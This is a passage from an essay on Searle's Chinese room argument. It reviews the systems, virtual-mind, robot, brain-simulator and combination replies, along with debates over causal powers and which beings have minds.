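In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who study the mind through neuroscience, object that Searle's third premise assumes that classical AI is wrong. They say this premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. The point of classical AI was to find out whether a system of symbols with the right structure, inputs and outputs could have the mental states that people have. They accept that it might not be able to, but say Searle isn't entitled to claim to know this in advance.

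They have a point, because Searle needs to support the premise with evidence his opponents don't already reject, and the main evidence is the Chinese room. So the formal argument can't be much stronger than the thought experiment it was meant to generalize.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the system as a whole understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper he uses for his calculations. He plays the role of a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions one by one, and no one expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself.

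Searle thought that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" would believe that a man who didn't understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, form a system that did. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that "bits of paper" understates the size of the system. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker in any conversation would be enormously complicated. He suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a system that might well have powers that none of its parts has.

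Dennett's main point, though, was that some things are true only of the whole person, and he thinks understanding is one of them. He had said earlier that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a person digests pizza but their stomach doesn't. Dennett answered that the example depends on the verb. A stomach digests pizza, but it doesn't enjoy pizza, and no one should expect to find a part of a person that does.

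#### Searle's answer: memorize everything

Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rule book and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him."

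This answer addresses the idea that the paper or the room supplied the missing understanding. But it assumes that a person understands Chinese if something inside him does, which isn't obviously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland compares the case to catching a cricket ball. Parts of a player's brain may solve equations that allow him to catch the ball, though he couldn't solve them himself and doesn't know that anything in his head is doing so. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't.

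Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether a Chinese subsystem could know more.

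Searle has a better point about the burden of proof. He says the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the man has a program and produces the right answers. Since the dispute is over whether those things are enough for understanding, his critics can't assume that they are. Searle adds that similar reasoning would credit the stomach with understanding, since one can describe digestion as processing information. So the systems reply shows at most that the man's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the room understands it.

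In the 1982 exchange, Searle denied ever arguing that the whole can't understand because its parts don't. He agreed that a whole can have properties its parts lack. His argument was that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meanings to the symbols.

This argument is better than the one about memorizing the rules, and Searle's opponents do need to explain how the symbols get their meaning. But the claim that the system can't attach meanings to symbols by running a program is very close to the claim that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, which the Chinese room was supposed to support. If Searle has to rely on that second claim to answer the systems reply, his argument is circular.

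### Could there be a second mind in the same head?

A variant called the virtual-mind reply holds that the running program creates a separate mind, and that this mind understands Chinese, while the man and the whole system do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested it in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The encyclopedia compares this to a video game, where one console can run both a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither character is identical to the console.

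The philosopher David Cole supports this reply by asking what the conversation would be like. Searle took his example from a program that answers a few questions about restaurants. But someone who could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would express memories and opinions that come from the program and are different from Searle's, and they wouldn't be about his height or breakfast. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is a person with those memories and opinions, not Searle.

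Cole adds a case in which one program answers in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages show different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind these answers, there seem to be two, and they can't both be identical with the single system that runs the program.

These cases don't show that such minds exist. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for two characters with different memories, even though neither character exists. Cole shows that if the program did produce someone who understood Chinese, we shouldn't expect that person to be Searle. So Searle's own lack of understanding isn't much evidence that the program produces no such person.

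#### Where the inference is open to doubt

The Chinese room argument runs as follows:

1. The man runs the program.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program does not produce an understanding of Chinese.

Critics have questioned all three steps. Fodor came to deny that the man runs the program, because in a proper computer one symbol causes the next directly, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism, and complained that Fodor didn't argue for it. It does seem odd to deny that someone is carrying out a program on the grounds that he is doing it deliberately. The philosopher Larry Hauser suggests that the man might understand Chinese without realizing it. This is possible, but a man who can't pick out the word for "hamburger" when he is hungry doesn't understand Chinese in any ordinary sense.

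The move to the conclusion is much more doubtful. It requires the assumption that any understanding a program produces must belong to whatever carries out the program's steps. We can see what this assumption does by separating two claims that someone might call strong AI:

- Anything that runs the right program thereby understands Chinese.
- Running the right program brings it about that something understands Chinese.

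If the man runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese, the first claim is false. The second could still be true, because the whole system or another mind might understand Chinese. Searle can fairly say that he refuted the claim he was targeting, because he defined strong AI as the view that the programmed computer itself is a mind. But the Chinese room doesn't refute the second claim, which also implies that programmers could create minds just by writing the right program.

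Some of Searle's allies have tried to close this gap. The physicist Roger Penrose imagines a version in which people across all of India do the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the steps could produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect their own consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions opposing evidence from Roger Sperry, whose experiments on patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres suggest that one brain can support two centers of consciousness. Each center had its own hemisphere in those patients, though. It would be much stranger for a second mind to arise from the man's own deliberate rule-following, as it would have to in Searle's case.

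The idea of a second mind is strange enough that many people will agree with Penrose. That strangeness is a reason to doubt that a second mind exists, but Searle needed to prove that it doesn't.

### Does the argument rest on intuition?

The philosopher Ned Block wrote in 1980 that Searle's argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block thinks that good evidence can sometimes override such intuitions. He also suggests that we might have to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people.

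Other thought experiments produce the opposite intuition. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing as it takes in and releases chemicals. Because none of the neurons understands English, they would find it hard to believe that together they produce someone who does, but they would be wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because our heads are full of meat.

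Searle rejects the charge, saying that his argument "has nothing to do with common sense" and depends on the difference between syntax and semantics. He is partly right. It's hardly doubtful that the man doesn't understand Chinese, since this is given at the start of the story and the man is in a good position to know. But the man is in no better position than anyone else to know whether the system or a second mind understands it, so on that question the argument does rely on what seems plausible to us.

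#### The luminous room

The Churchlands use the example of a luminous room to try to show how such reasoning can go wrong. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

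To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it is pitch-black.

Maxwell would still be right. The moving magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but the man moves it about a million billion times too slowly for human eyes to detect them. The critic wrongly concludes that there is no light because we can't see any. The Churchlands think Searle similarly treats the limits of our imagination as limits on what symbols can do.

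They agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expect classical AI to fail because the brain works differently. But they argue that only research, not a thought experiment, can show whether manipulating symbols could produce understanding.

Searle replies that the two cases aren't alike. Scientists could discover that light is electromagnetic because electromagnetic waves are physical things whose effects can be investigated. A computer's 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have no physical effects of their own. Their abstract properties are the only ones that matter, and "they are already well known." If the Churchlands instead mean the hardware's physical effects, the comparison works but no longer supports strong AI.

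This is the same dilemma Searle posed about running programs, and it has the same weakness. Understanding symbols in general isn't enough to know everything about a huge and intricate process in which physical states cause one another as the program requires. We might know every rule in Searle's rule book and still not know what following them all would produce.

But the comparison has a limit that favors Searle. Maxwell's defenders could point to many properties that light and electromagnetic waves share, and could in principle build an instrument to detect the slow waves in the dark room. No one has an instrument that detects understanding, or a theory of meaning as good as Maxwell's theory of light. The luminous room shows that an argument like Searle's can fail, so his argument is not a proof. But the luminous room gives us no particular reason to think that the Chinese room contains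 any understanding.

#### Would a faster room understand?

The luminous room also suggests that speed might matter, since the magnet would give off visible light if the man moved it fast enough. The man in the Chinese room is slow. If he does one step per second without a break, he will need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps per second does in one second.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett argues in "Fast Thinking," a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, that speed is essential to intelligence. In his view, a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond may not survive long in the wild, and it isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is.

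The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees. He thinks a system can be extremely slow and still think or be conscious. According to the encyclopedia, Searle's argument is also about understanding, not quick-wittedness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Searle agrees that speed is irrelevant, and this seems correct, since someone who takes a year to read a letter may still understand it perfectly well.

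Pinker makes the more modest claim that slowing down a computation makes us unwilling to call it understanding, just as we don't call very slow electromagnetic waves light. This implies that we may judge the slow room badly, not that it lacks understanding.

We can correct for this by imagining that the man works a billion times faster. He now answers questions about hamburgers as quickly as any Chinese speaker, which meets Dennett's requirement. The room may seem a little more like a mind, but the man still doesn't know that he is answering questions about hamburgers. We also can't tell from his speed whether something else in the room knows.

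## Would a body or an exact simulation of the brain make a difference?

Many critics accept that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese, however fast the room runs, but think that a different machine could. Some would give the computer a body to connect its symbols to real objects, such as hamburgers. Others would replace Schank's program with one that simulates the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain.

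### The robot reply

Suppose engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and the program makes the robot walk around, hammer nails and eat. According to the robot reply, this robot would understand things that Schank's computer doesn't. The idea is attractive because most of us learned what a hamburger is by seeing, making or eating one.

Searle first answers that the reply gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the outside world as well as on a program. He then imagines the man inside the robot in place of its computer. The man receives more Chinese symbols and more rules in English. Some of the symbols come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but nobody tells him this. He makes the robot raise its arm without intending to, or even knowing that there is a robot.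 Searle concludes that the man still understands nothing and that the robot has no thoughts.

Dennett suggested making the robot the man's own body. Searle replied that if the rules told the man to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant and so begin to learn Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane likewise thinks that a man who acted among Chinese people would come to realize what the symbols mean. This is plausible, but the man already has a mind, so his case doesn't show whether a body could make the symbols meaningful to something that had no understanding to begin with.

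The man's ignorance is poor evidence about the robot for the same reason it was poor evidence about a second mind in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which we ask the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might name an old friend, while the man, asked in English over the phone, would say he sees the same four walls. If the robot destroyed much of Tokyo, we wouldn't convict the man of it.

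### Does meaning depend on the outside world?

A more careful version of the robot reply relies on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, which he calls XYZ, instead of H2O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have been exactly alike apart from the water in their bodies. Putnam holds that when they say "water", the first refers to H2O and the second to XYZ, although nothing in their minds or brains explains the difference.

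Putnam later applied the idea to a brain in a vat, which has never had contact with the world and receives all its signals from a computer. He argued that such a brain couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" wouldn't refer to brains or vats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists think, roughly, that a state represents kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way, whether the state is in a brain, a computer or even a hydraulic system.

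Searle holds that a brain in a vat could have all the same thoughts as he does. He gives the example of seeing a tree. Light from the tree causes activity in his brain, which causes the experience. The same brain activity would produce the same experience without a tree. The outside world determines whether he is seeing a tree or hallucinating, but not what the experience represents.

In *Intentionality*, Searle answers the Twin Earth story with his account of perception, on which an experience represents its own cause. Roughly, each twin means by "water" whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing *this* experience. Each twin has a separate experience, so "this" picks out different stuff even though their heads are exactly alike. This is a good answer for people, but it requires someone who has experiences. If the robot has none, "this" has nothing to refer to, and Searle and the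 externalists still disagree about whether the camera's link to hamburgers could be enough by itself.

#### Fodor's objection

Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough to have that brain's beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs if it had the right causal links to the world, and that links passing through a man in the robot's head were obviously not the right ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection is that Searle shows that one kind of link fails and wrongly concludes that every kind would. Fodor admitted that no one knew what the right links were.

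Searle replied with a dilemma about a case in which egg foo yung, a kind of omelette, causes its symbol to appear in the room. If the man doesn't learn what the symbol means, this causal link has given it no meaning for him. If he does learn, the link worked by producing a thought in him, and that thought is something more than the link and the symbol.

The first half of this dilemma again looks for understanding in the man, but Fodor's claim is about a robot without a man in it. The second half assumes that a thought must be more than a state with the right links, which Fodor denies. Searle also said that the man could not interpret the symbol without some awareness of its link to the dish. But people who think about egg foo yung are not aware of any link between the dish and their neurons. If people can think about the dish without such awareness, Searle needs another reason to require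 it of robots.

Causes can sometimes determine what a thing is about without an interpreter. The encyclopedia's example is a photo of Alan Turing, which is still of him even if a viewer mistakes him for someone else. But a photo doesn't understand anything, so externalists need more than a causal link. They can say that a thought, unlike a photo, also guides what its owner does and concludes.

By 1991 Fodor had backed away from the robot reply and argued instead that the man in the Chinese room isn't running the program at all, a claim Searle thought desperate. Fodor's earlier objection was better, because if a symbol is connected to the world only through a man, that might well prevent the symbol from being about anything.

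### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply, but he also asked how symbols in a machine could get their meaning. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, so a person who knows none of them can never learn what any of them mean.

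Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols directly to the senses. If a system can recognize horses and stripes when it sees them, its symbols for both are grounded. It can then learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognize a zebra the first time it sees one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad thinks this counts against accounts of the mind that use only symbols, such as Fodor's. He also doubts that a machine could pass even a written Turing test without drawing on abilities to sense and act.

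A grounded robot could do what the man in the room can't, such as pick out a hamburger when someone uses the Chinese word for it. But in 2012 Harnad argued that even this robot would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding something. We can test whether a robot picks out the right object, but there is no comparable test for whether it feels anything when it does so. The need for feeling is also much more controversial than the need for grounding, since someone can believe that zebras have stripes while feeling nothing in particular about it, or while asleep.

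### The brain simulator reply

Schank's program represented facts about restaurants, but the one imagined in the brain simulator reply copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story and answers questions about it. If the speaker understands and the program goes through the same steps, it seems arbitrary to deny that the machine understands too.

Searle finds the brain simulation reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. In his main answer, the man operates a huge system of water pipes instead of handling symbols. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after the right "firings" the answer comes out at the other end. Searle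 says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that anyone who thinks the combination does should imagine the man working through all the firings in his head.

Searle's water-pipe version resembles the original argument but rests on different evidence. In the room, the man handled the symbols himself, so it seemed to matter that they meant nothing to him. Here he only turns valves, and he no more needs to understand Chinese than a brain's blood supply does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle now depends on our intuition that waterworks can't understand anything.

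The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar intuition three centuries ago. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk around inside. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception doesn't belong to machines. But Searle can't use this test because the brain would fail it too, since a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells passing chemicals to one another.

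Searle argues that the pipes copy the "formal structure" of the neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce intentional states. This may be true, but his evidence is that the pipes don't understand, and the reply's supporters have no reason to accept that.

The Churchlands suggested a different arrangement, with many simple units working at once, as neurons do. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each following a small set of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he found it obvious that they didn't understand Chinese, individually or together. Surely no individual in the gym understands Chinese, but individual neurons don't understand anything either, so we should expect this whether or not the whole gym understands.

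### Replacing neurons one at a time

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn asked in 1980 what would happen if chips gradually replaced the cells in your brain, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. He thought Searle's view implied that you would go on talking as you do now, but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it." Searle answered that whether silicon could do what neurons do is an empirical question. He denied only that running the right program would be enough.

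The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this idea with the Chinese room. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons replace the first one with a radio-controlled artificial neuron. Otto doesn't know that Searle is controlling it. When neighboring cells stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle then follows his rules for working valves and switches, which makes the artificial neuron release the same chemicals the old one would have. He would have to work impossibly fast. As the disease progresses, he takes over more and more of Otto's brain.

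Otto presumably still understands English after losing one neuron. If he understands nothing at the end, he must have lost his understanding along the way. A sudden loss would be strange, because a single neuron would then make the difference between meaning what he says and meaning nothing. If the loss is gradual, at some stage Otto only half means his words, though he speaks as fluently as ever and insists that he is fine.

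In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines a patient whose brain is gradually replaced with silicon chips. The patient feels himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object. Other people wouldn't notice, because his behavior doesn't change. Chalmers objects that nothing in the system could produce the patient's new belief that he is going blind, since the surviving neurons receive the same signals as before and so do the same things. Losing neurons might take away an experience, but it's hard to see how it could add a panic that affects nothing else in the brain.

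Searle would do better to say that Otto's understanding fades without Otto noticing. Something a little like this happens to some people who go blind from brain damage and sincerely deny it, but others can tell because they describe things that aren't there and walk into furniture. Otto makes no such mistakes, so neither he nor anyone else could detect his loss. It's then unclear what experiment could answer the question about silicon that Searle calls empirical.

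Chalmers thinks that if we can imagine gradually turning one system into another, or switching back and forth between them, it is implausible that only one of them has a basic mental property. David Cole and Robert Foelber go further and imagine a mind that moves, neuron by neuron, from a material brain to an immaterial one. That case won't persuade anyone who thinks an immaterial neuron makes no sense, but Otto's case is hard to dismiss.

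The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does. Copeland suggests that brains may contain real randomness, or basic operations that nobody could carry out by following rules. Otto's new brain also differs from a brain simulation on an ordinary computer. His artificial neurons sit where the old ones did, affect one another and move his mouth, whereas an ordinary computer may have a few processors updating a long list of numbers. Otto's case is a fairly good reason to think that a brain with artificial parts could still mean things. The case for a simulated brain is weaker, because it also assumes that this change in how the parts work together makes no difference.

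### Is simulated understanding more like a storm or a sum?

Searle thinks people should always have been suspicious of the idea that a computer simulation of understanding could really understand. No one expects a simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighborhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. He says that expecting understanding from a simulation confuses simulation with duplication.

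But some simulations do produce the real thing. Although the simulated storm contains no water, a program that simulates a person adding 17 and 25 does get 42. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine can calculate, though it has no intentionality. Some philosophers would object that the machine doesn't literally add and that people add by using it. Even so, the user gets an actual sum.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how the parts of a system are organized to affect one another. Getting the right sum plausibly meets this condition, but being wet doesn't.

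An artificial heart made of metal and plastic can pump blood, but a computer model of a heart cannot. A working heart has to produce that physical effect, but it can be made of different materials. If understanding is like this, a brain simulated on a desktop computer might lack it, while a robot running the same program might have it.

Pylyshyn objected that Searle's comparison of intentionality with lactation was irrelevant, because milk is a substance with a chemical definition and understanding isn't a substance. Searle replied that he did not think intentionality was a fluid. But if there is no substance to look for, it is much less clear what a simulation would leave out.

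Much of what we ordinarily call understanding a story resembles doing a sum. If a program infers that the man didn't eat the burned hamburger, its inference is as good as a person's. But Searle asks whether the words "man" and "hamburger" mean anything to the program, and comparing the program with a simulated storm doesn't answer that. The comparison persuades only people who already think that meaning depends on the brain's material as wetness depends on water. Chalmers's rule answers the question only if someone can show that meaning depends only on organization, and Otto's case is some evidence that it does.

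The distinction between simulation and duplication can also be used against Searle. A man working alone could simulate the Churchlands' network one step at a time, and he wouldn't understand Chinese. But Copeland points out that if a simulation can lack the properties of what it simulates, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the network wouldn't understand it.

### The combination reply

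Supporters of the combination reply ask us to imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its head. The computer is programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot's behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. Surely, they say, we would have to attribute intentionality to the system as a whole.

Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that the robot had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks its appearance and behavior would be enough to convince us, even without the brain-shaped computer. But if we learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols according to rules, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy." More generally, once we could explain its behavior by a formal program, we would have no reason to think it had a mind.

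Searle concedes that we could reasonably believe the robot had thoughts, but not that it would have them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up his position as "zero times three is naught", meaning that three replies that fail separately also fail together. That doesn't follow, since fuel, oxygen and heat can start a fire together but not separately. The robot's body could give the simulated brain the links to the world it lacks, and the simulated brain could supply an inner organization that Schank's program lacks.

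Searle's reason for changing his mind about the robot is also too strong. As in Kim's problem, a complete neuroscience could presumably explain a person's movements without mentioning beliefs, but we wouldn't conclude that people have no beliefs. He could reply that each of us knows from our own case that a brain produces thoughts. He also says we attribute thoughts to dogs and monkeys partly because their eyes, noses and skin show that they are made of similar stuff to us. The robot fails that test, but a Martian might too, and Searle allows that Martians could have thoughts.

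## Which beings does Searle credit with minds, and can he justify the line?

Searle counts human beings as machines, and he denies thoughts to many living things, such as thirsty lawns and livers. People often simplify his view to the claim that living things have minds and everything else is a mere machine. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on his view, minds "must result from biological processes."

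### Searle's closing questions

Near the end of his 1980 article, Searle puts a series of questions to himself:

1. Could a machine think? Yes, because people are machines and they think.
2. Could a machine that people had built think? Yes, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects."
3. Could a digital computer think? Yes, if that means anything one can correctly describe as running a program, because he believes human beings also fit that description.
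4. Could something think solely because it runs the right program? No.

Searle considers the last question the right one to ask, and says people usually confuse it with one of the others. His answer doesn't rule out a thinking laptop just because a laptop is a computer, but it implies that something besides the program would have to be responsible for the thinking.

Searle allows that Martians might have thoughts even if their brains contained none of the substances found in ours. He considers this a question for scientists, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.

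Some critics at Berkeley thought this openness made his argument harmless to artificial intelligence. Their "many mansions" reply was that Searle had wrongly assumed AI would always rely on the computers of his day. They argued that engineers might eventually build devices with whatever processes give brains their intentionality, and that those devices would be artificial intelligence too. Searle's only objection is that this trivializes strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. He thought the original thesis was interesting because it made a definite claim about programs.

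This is a fair answer, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular robot has thoughts, which is what many people most want to know. They may not care whether the thoughts come from its program or its circuits. To answer them, Searle would have to say which processes produce thoughts.

Searle sometimes writes as if he knew which materials can have intentionality. For example, he rules out computers built from water pipes or toilet paper because they are made of "the wrong kind of stuff". But if it's an open question what Martian brains could be made of, it should also be an open question, at least in principle, whether water pipes could have intentionality, even though most of us would agree that toilet paper is very unlikely to think.

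### Dogs and thermostats

Searle gives two reasons why we naturally attribute thoughts to apes, monkeys and dogs. One is that we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise. If a dog hears someone open a can, runs to its bowl and stares at its owner, it's hard to explain this without saying that the dog wants food and expected to find some. The other is that these animals' bodies are enough like ours for us to assume that similar mechanisms cause their behavior.

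Together these are good reasons to think that dogs have minds, since similar causes usually have similar effects. But they can't be requirements for having a mind, or Searle would have to exclude his Martians. They also don't help much with animals that are less like us. An octopus has neurons, but many of them are in its arms. We can't say whether its nervous system is similar enough to ours without knowing in what respects it has to be similar, and we can't learn that from the fact that octopuses have eyes.

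At the other extreme, Searle concludes that a thermostat isn't a candidate for having beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs" and that most machines capable of solving problems seem to have them. Searle asks his readers to think hard for one minute about what the "hunk of metal on the wall" would need in order to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need contents and conditions of satisfaction, and they could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious.

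Searle goes further and says that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He admits that he asserts this without argument. He is very probably right about thermostats, but what seems obvious at the start of an inquiry can be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes thought a being without speech had no mind. Anyone who started from that supposed fact would have to reject Searle's view that dogs have minds.

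Searle's better argument is that if even thermostats have beliefs, "the mind is everywhere," and AI can't explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) gave a partial answer. He wrote that there is almost never an interesting way to interpret an object as having beliefs and goals if neither design nor natural selection produced it, which excludes hurricanes. He also denied that people can interpret machines however they like. He thought that a reasonably elaborate robot would fit only one interpretation, just as a long coded message almost never has two solutions that both make sense.

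By this standard, McCarthy's thermostat was a poor example. When it turns on the heating, we could say it believes that the room is cold, that its metal strip has bent, or that it's time for heat. It does too little for us to choose between these. A dog that expects food will sniff at the bowl, follow whoever is holding the can and lose interest after eating, which rules out many other accounts of what it believes. McCarthy could therefore distinguish dogs from thermostats by how much we can learn about their beliefs from their behavior. But this is a difference of degree, and Searle thinks thermostats have no beliefs at all. To justify that, he relies on the claim that thermostats lack the brain's capacity to produce mental states.

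### What does "causal powers equal to the brain's" mean?

Two of the numbered steps in the abstract of Searle's article concern us here:

- (4) Anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
- (5) Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

The word "equal" is ambiguous, since powers can be equal in one respect or in all. Acetaminophen relieves pain, as aspirin does, though its chemistry is different. But unlike aspirin, it does little to prevent blood clots.

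If "equal" means only "also able to produce intentionality", step (4) is as trivial as Searle says. Step (5) then excludes only programs by themselves, which he had already excluded by claiming that running a program isn't sufficient.

If "equal" means sharing the brain's chemistry, step (4) is a substantial claim, but Searle hasn't supported it. The fact that brains produce intentionality in one way doesn't show that there are no other ways.

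Searle's remarks about Martians fit the trivial reading. But he also says that intentionality is as likely as lactation to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins." This claim is much stronger, though a reader who has just agreed to the trivial one could easily think that the stronger one follows from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many critics accused Searle of "substance chauvinism," a prejudice in favor of brains over silicon. The charge is a bit unfair, since he allows that Martians could think. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, made a better criticism. She argued that what matters psychologically is the information the brain's biochemistry carries, not the biochemistry itself. Pinker similarly located the brain's powers in the patterns of connection between its neurons. Neither proved that a computer with the right patterns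 would understand anything. But their account of the relevant powers is at least as specific as Searle's, and he gives us no way to tell whether it is wrong.

Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, tries to supply the missing detail on Searle's behalf. He proposes that a thing has the brain's causal powers if its parts work in the same way as the brain's, or in an analogous way. Because the brain's parts affect one another through electrical currents, he concludes that something else will have the same intentional states only if its parts interact electrically in a similar way. Whitmer thinks Searle could accept a brain in which microchips had replaced all the neurons, because the electrical interactions would remain. A program that merely represented the chips' open and closed gates as 0s and 1s would not be enough.

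This has the advantage of giving "causal powers" a definite meaning, but the argument is invalid. Whitmer assumes that having the brain's powers is enough for having intentional states, but concludes that nothing without such powers could have intentional states. By the same reasoning, because aspirin is enough to relieve pain, only something that works like aspirin can relieve it. He also doesn't explain why electricity should matter more than, say, the speed of the signals or the pattern of connections.

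### Dennett's objection: the brain's power to control behavior

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) agrees with Searle that the brain has impressive causal powers, and even that they may depend on its biology. But by these powers Dennett means the ability to guide a body through the world by seeing, talking and deciding quickly enough to be useful.

Dennett gives an example of how biology could matter to these powers. The brain does a huge number of things at once, and the molecules inside each neuron might also process information, which he considers unlikely but not disproved. A computer simulating all those molecules could have the right program and still be far too slow to control a body, because its parts would be larger and slower than the molecules. Dennett was therefore willing to bet that if he ever met something as clever as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, an organic brain would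 be controlling it.

Language models running on ordinary chips now converse at least as fast as people do, so Dennett has lost the part of this bet about conversation. But his objection to Searle doesn't depend on the bet. If biology mattered in the way Dennett describes, we could find out, because a machine without it would be slower or clumsier.

Searle distinguishes the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to produce behavior. He says a robot might get along perfectly well in the world and yet be a "total zombie", with no mental states at all. Dennett finds it puzzling that Searle nevertheless calls it an empirical question whether silicon could produce intentionality, since it is unclear what observation would answer it. If surgeons opened your head and found chips, Searle thinks you would know that chips can produce thoughts, but no one else would. If they found chips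 in someone else's head, you still wouldn't know whether chips can produce thoughts, however intelligently that person behaved.

Dennett then asks how Searle knows that all human brains produce intentionality. Perhaps left-handed people's brains only imitate the behavior of brains that do. Asking left-handers wouldn't help, since they would say they had thoughts in either case.

Searle has a reasonable answer to the question about left-handers. He knows that his own brain produces thoughts, and left-handers' brains contain the same kinds of cells and develop in much the same way. It would be very strange if the small differences mattered that much. The same reasoning supports the belief that dogs have minds, though less strongly, because it weakens as the differences increase. We can conclude almost nothing from it about Martians or silicon chips. So Searle can justify many of his beliefs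 about which beings have minds, but he can't justify drawing the line in a particular place.

Dennett concludes that Searle has given biochemistry the same mysterious power that Descartes gave to the immaterial soul. Dennett counts as evidence not just outward behavior but any process that others could observe, including what goes on in a person's gut or RNA. By that standard, control is the only relevant power of the brain for which there is public evidence. The brain could still have another power, and Searle thinks that each of us has private evidence of one, but such evidence can't help him decide about anyone else's brain.

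### The other minds reply

The same problem arises without any mention of the brain. According to the other minds reply, your only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior, so if a computer behaves the same way, you ought to say that it understands Chinese too.

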